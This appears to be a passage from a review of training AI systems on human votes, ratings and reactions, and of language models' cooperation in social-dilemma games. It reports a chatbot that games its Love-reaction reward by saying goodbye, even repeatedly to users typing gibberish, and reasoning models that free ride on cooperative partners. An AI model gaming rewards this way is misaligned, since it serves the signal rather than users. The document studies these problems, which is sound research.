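In the voting experiments, participants first played ten rounds under an equal split, then ten under each of two mechanisms, which they knew only as referees "A" and "B". They then voted for one of the two. The vote affected the last four rounds, which also paid money. If three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75% chance of playing those rounds under A. Because there were only two options and this lottery chose between them, nobody could gain by voting against the mechanism they preferred.

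These voters, unlike annotators, had seen how each rule changed their own earnings and whether it led other players to stop contributing. Everyone the rule affected also had a vote, unlike the absent sister in the earlier example.

The stakes were small, though. Participants earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and one vote shifted the odds for four rounds by 25 percentage points. If every round went like the one in the table, Ben would get 2 more coins a round under the relative split than under the equal one, so his vote would be worth 2 coins on average.

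### Training a mechanism to win votes

Holding real elections throughout training would have taken too much time and money, so the researchers simulated the players. They collected 4,809 ten-round games in pilot experiments with about 4,000 people. They then trained a neural network on these games to predict a player's next contribution from what everyone had put in and received so far.

For the votes, they used a fixed formula. The pilots had shown that votes depended most on a player's payouts relative to the coins that player started with. If $R_A$ is the sum of $y_i/e_i$ over the ten rounds under mechanism A, and $R_B$ is the same sum under B, then

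$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \sigma\big(1.4\,[R_A - R_B]\big)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with relative payout as the score. A player whose total is 1 higher under A votes for it 80% of the time. A difference of 1 is 4 extra coins over the ten rounds for Ben and 10 for Ann. A mechanism could therefore win simulated votes from tail players with fewer coins, as long as it did not drive the head player to stop contributing.

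The mechanism, a neural network, took each player's starting coins and contribution for the current round and divided the fund into four shares. It had no memory of earlier rounds and treated all four seats alike. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to win votes against the relative split, which had beaten the other simple rules in simulated elections. They then tested it on new people, whose games could be added to the data for another cycle.

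### What people voted for

The table combines the published results with a breakdown by starting coins from the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). The last two columns cover only the most unequal and the fully equal groups.

| Rival | Votes for the trained mechanism | Share | Tail players start with 2 | Everyone starts with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 513 of 776 | 66% | 57% | 71% |
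| Proportional split | 450 of 740 | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Relative split | 951 of 1,768 | 54% | 44% | 65% |
| Mechanism trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57% | 55% | 48% |

For the relative split, the published text gives a total of 1,744 votes and a share of 54.5%. But the breakdown adds up to 1,768 votes, which fits the number of participants. With that total, the share is 53.8%.

Like the relative split, the trained mechanism compensated for unequal starts by paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it also penalised free riding, returning almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing social dilemmas prefer rules that allow penalties for free riders. The vote against the relative split is the most direct test of this, because the two rules differ mainly in that penalty, and the margin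 in that vote was narrow.

The trained mechanism's advantage also disappeared when starting coins were most unequal. The researchers report no reliable difference for the two most unequal conditions combined, but their test was one-sided, so it could detect only a win for the trained mechanism. Where tail players had 2 coins, the mechanism lost 162 votes to 210. A simple two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.01, though it overstates the evidence because the four votes in a group are not independent.

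The simulated voters were good enough for training a popular rule, but they did not predict where it would be unpopular. In the preprint's simulations, the trained mechanism won 51% to 52% of votes against the relative split in all five conditions, while its share of real players' votes ranged from 44% to 65%.

The rational players in the last row were simulated and adjusted their contributions to earn as much as possible, without learning from human play. When players started with unequal amounts, the mechanism trained on them paid mainly the three tail players. With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two mechanisms were equally popular, so the human data seem to have mattered only when players started with unequal amounts.

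Koster and colleagues also tested whether human referees could do better than the trained mechanism. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour and paid them £2 per vote. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the trained mechanism. The human referees responded less to contributions than the mechanism did, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large share of the little they had. The referees had practised on only a few games and the network had trained on many thousands, but the researchers argue that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment.

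### HCMD-zero

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the first method's need for a fixed formula for votes and a strong rival to train against. The researchers started with a random mechanism and had each group play two games under identical copies of it. The games differed because people played differently, and participants voted for the one they preferred. The researchers then trained simulated players on these games and votes, improved the mechanism in simulated elections against copies of itself, and ran the new version with new people. They repeated this seven times with 1,656 participants.

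Repetition matters because people change their behaviour when the rule changes. Models fitted to early groups predicted later groups less well, because the later groups were responding to a better mechanism. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, calls this a paradox because researchers need a good model of people to find a good mechanism, but need the mechanism to collect the data for the model.

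The new vote model was in effect a Bradley-Terry reward model that scored whole games. Its labels came from people who had played both games for money. The model could use every player's contributions and payouts, so it did not assume that people vote for their own gain.

The final mechanism resembled the earlier one but needed only about a quarter of the data. It won 54.3% of votes against the relative split (p just under 0.06) and matched it on contributions and inequality. In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe the mechanism as more popular than strong human-designed policies. That is a generous reading, since the vote was borderline and tested the mechanism against only one rival.

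Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that the method collects data from people living under unfinished rules, starting with random ones. This is harmless when only a few coins are at stake but could do damage if the rules governed benefits or wages. The researchers suggest limiting the available rules in advance or starting from a mechanism trained in simulation.

### Voting for one's own gain

After voting, participants in the Democratic AI experiments answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave them individually better off. The answer about individual gain was by far the strongest predictor of the vote. The other answers, except the one about leniency, also predicted it. The researchers conclude that voting was mostly but not exclusively self-interested. Since people answered after voting, some may have been justifying their choice.

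Self-interested votes are still useful, because a count of votes from everyone affected shows how many people a rule serves, which an outside annotator could only guess. But the count does not show how much each person gains or loses. In the worked round, if the split changes from proportional to relative, Ann loses 4 coins, Ben and Cara gain 1.6 each, and Dan gains 0.8. If everyone votes for their own gain, the relative split wins three votes to one, and it would still win if Ann lost far more.

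A developer could train on the answers to the fairness question instead. Those answers would be closer to a judgement of fairness, but they would not affect what anyone earned, so they would lack the main advantage of votes over labels.

Participants could also try to influence the training. The lottery removes any reason to misstate a preference within one game, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may act strategically if they know their behaviour will shape a future mechanism. The paid volunteers in these studies had little reason to do so, but taxpayers or rival companies would have much to gain.

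### Majority against minority

In these experiments, the people who started with less were always the majority, so a mechanism could win the vote only by helping them. If they were the minority, a mechanism could win without helping them, assuming all players contribute everything they have and vote for the rule that pays them more.

| Group | Proportional split | Relative split | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
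| One player with 10 coins, three with 2 | 16 to the richer player, 3.2 to each of the others | 6.4 to each player | Relative, 3 to 1 |
| Three players with 10 coins, one with 2 | 16 to each richer player, 3.2 to the other | 12.8 to each player | Proportional, 3 to 1 |

The poorer players have the same claim in both groups, because they gave everything and started with less through no fault of their own. In the second group, the richer players would outvote the poorer one, since the relative split would cost each of them 3.2 coins and gain the poorer player 9.6. A network trained to maximise votes in such groups would gain few votes by redistributing, so the progressive rule that Koster and colleagues found depends partly on how they set up the game.

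A minority in this game also has some protection if the others need its money, and much less if they don't. In the first group, the fund falls from 25.6 coins to 9.6 if the richer player stops contributing, which is why neglecting that player backfired. In the second group, it falls only from 51.2 to 48 if the poorer player stops.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. This reply works for broad questions of rich and poor, but not for a small ethnic group, or for disabled people whose needs cost more to meet. They also suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, similar to the legal protections in democracies, and the preprint mentions hard or soft constraints.

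Such constraints could work, but someone would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly. The researchers present voting as a way to spare AI developers from choosing an objective, and a constraint would give part of that choice back to them. Someone also has to choose the voters. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the studies used a crowdsourcing platform and a simple majority rule. They suggest carefully selected stakeholders, other voting rules and randomly chosen representatives as possible improvements.

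### Replacing votes with total earnings

In a later study of shared resources, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) reward the mechanism for the total that players keep instead of for votes. They list the use of votes among the simplifying assumptions of the earlier work. In their game, a mechanism hands out resources from a common pool of up to 200 units. Each of four players decides how much to return and keeps the rest. The returned amount grows by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool runs out.

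Under an equal allocation, the pool usually collapsed. When players received resources in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded. These games lasted longer, but none finished with all four players still active. The trained mechanism produced about 150% more total earnings than the proportional rule, and its Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4. It typically withheld resources from free riders for one to five rounds, then gave them a generous amount to bring them back.

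The researchers used this behaviour to design a simpler rule that they could explain to players. With $R$ units in the pool, the rule divides a fraction $w$ equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, where

$$w = (R/200)^{22}$$

The simple rule divides about 10% equally when the pool holds 180 units, and everything equally when the pool is full. The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compares this rule with a retrained network, using 80 groups for each. The network produced higher total earnings, while the simple rule produced more equal earnings. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

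A reward based on total earnings would therefore select the network, although the people living under it preferred the alternative. This is good evidence that people's preferences contain information that payoffs leave out, but it is less clear what that information is. Players may have wanted more equality or trusted a rule that somebody had explained to them. The preferences also came from ratings, not from votes that decided the group's next rule.

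### From four players to public policy

The investment game is unusually simple. The fund always grows by a factor of 1.6, everyone sees all contributions after each round, and nobody outside the group gains or loses. The players receive their starting coins at random, so Ann can't claim to have earned her 10. A tax system has none of these features, and its effects may appear only years after people vote on it.

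Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way for researchers to discover policies, which elected representatives then decide whether to adopt. They stress that they are not proposing "AI government". People also choose the rival mechanisms and examine what the network has learned. The researchers left memory out of the network partly so that they could plot its rule on a simple chart. They leave open whether people would trust a mechanism they knew an AI had designed, or would vote the same way if they read a description of the rules instead of experiencing them.

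In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling work on voting and social choice "democratic" when it is only loosely connected to the word's political meaning. An article in Communications of the ACM extends the objection to AI systems that mediate political discussion, arguing that they can't replace the relationships people build by deliberating together. Tacchetti and colleagues largely accept the point about voting. They write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They hope that language models will help people reach agreement through discussion.

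No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on votes by people with money at stake. The nearest work uses language models to design mechanisms, but scores the mechanisms by a formula the researchers chose in advance rather than by votes. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) considers people who bid for shared items when there is no seller to receive the payments. The aim is to return as much of the money as possible to the bidders. Each person's refund depends only on the others' bids, so nobody can raise their own refund by lying, which in theory guarantees honest bidding.

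The vote model in HCMD-zero could in principle learn from conversations as well as from games played with coins. People who share a budget could work with one AI assistant for a week and another the next, then vote on which would manage the budget for the following month. The main obstacle would be the cost of the data. Balaguer and colleagues' study cost about $40,000, or roughly $24 per participant, and each participant cast one vote on a game that took minutes.

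## Ratings and reactions collected on live platforms

Large platforms collect opinions much more cheaply than experiments that pay for each vote, because people leave them while using the service. Meta has trained a chatbot on the hearts that users attach to its answers. Each heart records one person's reaction. X, formerly Twitter, collects ratings of fact-checking notes from volunteers who often disagree about politics, and computes a score that depends on whether people with opposing views approve. Researchers have proposed using those ratings as a reward.

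### Predicting a Love reaction

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so they over-sampled messages with Love reactions to make up 100,000 of the million training examples. Each example contains up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 for a Love reaction or 0 for none. The model outputs the probability of a Love reaction and is trained with the same kind of loss as the outcome reward models in the first section.

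These answers come from different conversations, unlike the answers in a preference pair. To see whether this matters, the researchers split up the pairs in a public preference dataset and trained a model on the separate answers. It ranked answers to the same prompt only 3% less accurately than a model trained on intact pairs. However, annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas a missing heart may mean only that the user never adds hearts.

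On Meta's own data, the reward model was good at the narrow task of predicting Love reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards. Two came from models of helpfulness and safety that were trained on annotators' preference labels, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third supplemented those labels with the predicted chance of a Love reaction, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. In a live test, users were randomly assigned to one of the three versions, and each version answered about a million prompts.

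| Measure | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise at the higher weight is probably real. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

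Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages aren't meaningful because Bradley-Terry scores can only be compared by their differences. The first and last versions differ by 0.25 on average, and with a gap of that size annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it contradicts the paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety.

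Users often add a heart as they leave, and the model learned to exploit this by saying goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this.

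### The person outside the chat

A Love reaction doesn't show how an answer affects anyone other than the user. If a man who skipped his sister's wedding adds a heart to an answer that takes his side, the label is 1 even if his sister would have found the answer unfair. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side. Relationship support was among the three uses where Love reactions rose most in Meta's test, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the advice had become more one-sided. They trained their safety model on prompts with harmful intent, so it would probably miss unfair advice about a family quarrel.

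Collecting more hearts would not solve this, because each one comes from the person who asked for the advice, nor would it make the hearts representative of users. Suppose half of all users are expressive and add a heart to 1 in 100 answers they like, while the rest do so for 1 in 1,000. A cheerful answer pleases 60% of the expressive users and 20% of the others, while a plain answer pleases 30% of the expressive users and 80% of the others. The plain answer pleases more people, 55% against 40%. But if 10,000 users see each answer, the cheerful one receives 31 hearts and the plain one 19.

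Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlate with users coming back. When Love reactions made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback measure, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher. This supports using Love reactions to measure satisfaction, but the evidence is limited because people also return to chatbots that flatter them.

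### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began on X in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then shows the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful to everyone. As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain, the core of the scoring algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

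$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient this user is compared with others. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, is what remains after accounting for these terms. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns of agreement in past ratings, without any data on users' politics, and on X these viewpoints line up closely with left and right.

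The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a penalty weight of 0.15 for $i_n$ and 0.03 for $f_n$. Because the penalty on $f_n$ is lower, the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. The basic rule publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

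Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and $f_u$ is 1 for raters on the right and −1 for raters on the left. Ten raters rate each of two notes.

| | Right-leaning raters | Left-leaning raters | Average rating | Score $i_n$ | Viewpoint $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8, all rating it 1 | 2, both rating it 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 5, averaging 0.7 | 5, averaging 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

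For note A, $0.2 + i_n + f_n$ must equal 1 and $0.2 + i_n - f_n$ must equal 0, which gives a score of 0.3. The same calculation gives note B a score of 0.5. The penalties would lower both scores slightly. Only note B would be published, even though note A has the higher average and would win a simple majority vote. The score therefore offers some of the protection that Koster and colleagues' vote-winning mechanism lacked, because a large camp can't outvote a small one by size alone.

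### From ratings to a reward

Li and colleagues propose training language models on these ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several kinds of users would rate a draft note. The system would then compute the score $i_n$ from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

With the values above, a draft predicted to get 1 from the right and 0.2 from the left would earn 0.4, and one predicted to get 0.7 from both would earn 0.5. The advantage of predicting each group separately, rather than predicting hearts, is that a group's influence need not depend on how often its members react. But the model still needs enough ratings from each group to learn from.

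Li and colleagues expect two main problems. A model could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and it could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing.

### What X has trained since

X's own team has since trained a model on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model with extra training to research and write notes, based on information about what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not say what the reward was, so it is unclear whether they followed the proposal, which three of them had co-written.

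CN Grok is part of the Community Writer, a larger system that submits notes under the same rules as outside AI writers. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings.

These results can't be credited to the training alone, because the system also chooses which posts to write about, filters its drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly. In its four main feeds, it submitted nothing for 70% to 88% of the posts it had drafted notes for. It also uses Grok 4.20, an ordinary model with detailed instructions, as a second writer. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a note from each writer, which would allow a direct comparison, but Miller and colleagues do not report one.

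A language model can do well at this task without special training. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X that relied on prompts, web searches and quality checks. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was 0.01, so the claim that the notes appeal across the political spectrum is true mainly in the sense that no group rated them lower than human notes.

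Training on community ratings is therefore feasible, but there is no published evidence of how much it adds beyond good prompting and filtering. Outside researchers have limited ability to measure this because X prohibits developers from using its API or content to train a foundation or frontier model.

### Common ground, cooperation and fair shares

Agreement between opposing groups is harder to get than a heart reaction from one user, and it is some evidence of quality. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the score measures common ground, not cooperation, because neither group has to give anything up for a note to succeed. A true note that contradicts what one group firmly believes may score lower than a vague one that both accept.

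A writer can also raise its success rate by avoiding disputes. The Community Writer uses a separate model to predict which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and this filter drops 83% of the posts in its largest feed. Many of the dropped posts are seen by few people. But the filter may also drop posts because the camps are unlikely to agree on them, and those are the posts where a mediator would be most useful.

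A division that both sides find acceptable isn't necessarily fair either. In the earlier example, two people earned 120 dollars together, one working eight hours and the other four. Suppose many people in each position rate possible splits. Those who worked longer give 80–40 a 1 and 60–60 a 0.2, the others do the reverse, and both groups give 70–50 a 0.7. The compromise scores 0.5 and the other two splits 0.4, although the compromise is neither equal nor proportional to hours worked. If those who worked four hours came to believe they deserved 80 dollars, the most acceptable compromise would probably move towards them, even though nobody's work had changed.

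### Who rates, and in good faith

Community Notes relies on volunteers who choose what to rate. Suppose ten right-leaning users give a note an average of 0.9 and nobody on the left rates it. In the simplified model, $i_n$ and $f_n$ must then add up to about 0.7, but the ratings don't determine how much belongs to each. Because the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, the best fit sets the note's score, $i_n$, to about 0.12 and its viewpoint, $f_n$, to about 0.58. The low score is a sensible precaution against one-sided approval, but it also keeps the note hidden even if the left would have liked it too.

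The volunteers are also not typical users. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. The feedback generally improved the notes, but most of it came from experienced contributors. Collaborative Notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI writers alone, largely because they received too few ratings.

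Unlike the voters in Koster and colleagues' games, raters do not have money at stake or live under a rule they have chosen. They may still care a great deal about which notes appear, which gives them a reason to rate dishonestly. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters worked together to mark down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published only 1% of that side's notes, down from about 20%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters working together could be enough.

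The algorithm tries to exclude raters who often disagree with its final decisions. This works when dishonest raters are rare, but a large enough group can avoid exclusion by changing those decisions. The simulated attackers were unusually effective because they could recognise helpful notes and marked them down at every opportunity. X can also use measures against coordinated accounts that the simulation left out, so the exact percentages may not apply to the platform. Still, a reward model trained on manipulated ratings would learn to give low scores to the targeted side's notes, including new ones that nobody had attacked.

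Even if every rater is honest, the score can bridge only the divisions that the algorithm represents. The algorithm places each person at one point on a single line, which on X runs from left to right. Suppose people use the same system to rate two routes for a new road. The first passes a village where 5% of the raters live, half of them on the left and half on the right. The villagers rate it 0 and everyone else rates it 0.8, so each political camp averages 0.76 and the route scores 0.56. The second route avoids the village, gets 0.7 from everyone and scores 0.5. A language model trained on this score would learn to recommend the road through the village.

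## Whether cooperation in one game carries over to other settings

Most of the studies so far tested a model in the same kind of setting that produced its reward. But an assistant that learned to cooperate in a coin game may later advise people, haggle for them or share resources with another company's agents. There is little direct evidence on whether cooperation transfers to such settings. In new games, Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model still favoured the move it had learned instead of pursuing the goal behind it, and Lu and colleagues' moral model made fair offers that did not follow from its own formula.

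Most other studies on this question tested finished models without training them further, so they can show how stable cooperation is when the setting changes, but not which reward would make it more stable.

### The same game with different numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five commercial models without training them. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation in which the numbers are penalties. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

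The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns of the table give the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Persona gap, factors up to 0.1 | Persona gap, larger factors |
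|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. The five-model average moved by only 15 points because some models became more cooperative while others became less so. The size of the effect also depended on the language, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English.

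The negative persona gaps are odder, with Qwen cooperating far more when the prompt called it selfish. Han and colleagues do not establish why, but the models may sometimes treat the penalties as rewards, which would explain the result. Two players who both "defect" would then get 6 points each, and two who both "cooperate" would get only 2. A player would also score more by "cooperating" whatever the partner did, getting 10 instead of 6 if the partner "defected" and 2 instead of 0 if the partner "cooperated". A selfish agent would therefore choose the move that the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would choose the one they count as defection.

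The penalties are easy to misread as rewards because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study from the same group, ranks the same four numbers as though 10 were the best result. If misreading explains much of the pattern, some of the "cooperation" in the table is an attempt to exploit the partner.

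Reciprocity is also hard to infer from a cooperation rate. In all five models, an agent's choice depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, and Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Under tit-for-tat, an agent's choice would depend only on its partner's previous move.

### The same game with a moral story

A change of scale should not affect behaviour, but a moral reason to cooperate should. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* compares neutral versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with versions that have moral stakes. The nine models had no extra training, and the prompts gave them no explicit goal.

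In one story, two companies each decide whether to train a language model on data that violates users' privacy. The companies compete for 100 users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, and each gets 30. The other stories are about business partners who have promised to report their earnings truthfully, and manufacturers who can save money by polluting.

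The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative or, for the public goods game, the share of money contributed. Half the partners always cooperated and half always defected.

| Model | Reasoning model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9% | 48.7% |
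| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All the models cooperated more in the moral versions, but by very different amounts. They cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when low earnings could end the game early. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rewording the prompts had much less effect than changing the situation. Their scores moved by about 2 points on average across three paraphrases of two set-ups.

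Most models behaved best in the contract story, towards a business partner, and worst in the privacy story, where the victims are users who take no part in the game. This might mean that models neglect people outside the game, but it could also be because the agents are partners in the contract story and rivals in the other two. A version in which two partners can harm an outsider would distinguish between these explanations.

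These scores measure how willing an agent is to give up reward to follow a norm, not how skilled it is at cooperating. A fixed partner doesn't respond to the agent's choices, so cooperating can't bring any reward later, and an agent that keeps giving to a constant defector gets a full score. The reciprocal agents that Piche and colleagues trained would lose points for protecting themselves against such a partner.

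### Reasoning models and free riding

Several reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have cooperated less than ordinary chatbots. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds in one-shot games, again without training any models. Its public goods game follows the earlier four-person example, in which players get back only half of what they put in. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

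| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The researchers also ran ten-round public goods games in groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1s earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

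*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a longer game, in which seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep and could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. If everyone contributed everything, each agent ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

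Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the original human experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and o1-mini only 5.4. In 69% of cases, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer, which none of the four ordinary models did. Every model, including those that reached high contributions, rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often.

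Both studies compare models that differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so either could explain the difference in cooperation. Testing the same model with and without extra reasoning separates the two. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer cut cooperation by 58%. The model's weights did not change, so deliberation alone can make a model less cooperative.

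Some of that fall may be due to the content of the steps. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Steps that ended by considering the group's total might have produced a different result.

Other comparisons within a single model do not show the same fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed when the researchers switched on its extended thinking. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The result for the high setting is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, in which 30% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Still, the three results together make it unlikely that longer reasoning always produces greed. More probably, it strengthens whatever considerations a model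 learned in training to look for, and these differ between developers.

A clean test would be to train one copy of a base model on mathematics and another on a social reward, then compare both with reasoning switched on and off. None of these studies does this. This gap matters for the trained agents in earlier sections because some of them learned with reasoning switched off. A developer who trains such a model to cooperate would need to check that it still does so with reasoning switched on.

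These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their cooperation rates may not apply to current systems. Han and colleagues tested newer models but did not vary how long they reasoned, so their results can't confirm or refute the pattern.

### New partners and open-ended situations

Few real situations have a payoff table and only two options. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which agents dealt with strangers through conversation. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a language model, as game master, decides what happens after each character speaks or acts.

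All 25 teams used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, without training it, and wrote code around it to manage its memory, calculations and prompts. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios were variations on five situations: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing classic games.

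The strike is a social dilemma because wages rise if enough workers join, but a worker who stays at work gets paid in the meantime. The organisers placed submitted agents in two kinds of group. In the first, most players were copies of the submitted agent, to test whether the agent kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In the second, the agent was alone among strangers, some of them uncooperative, and had to work out their customs.

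The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion.

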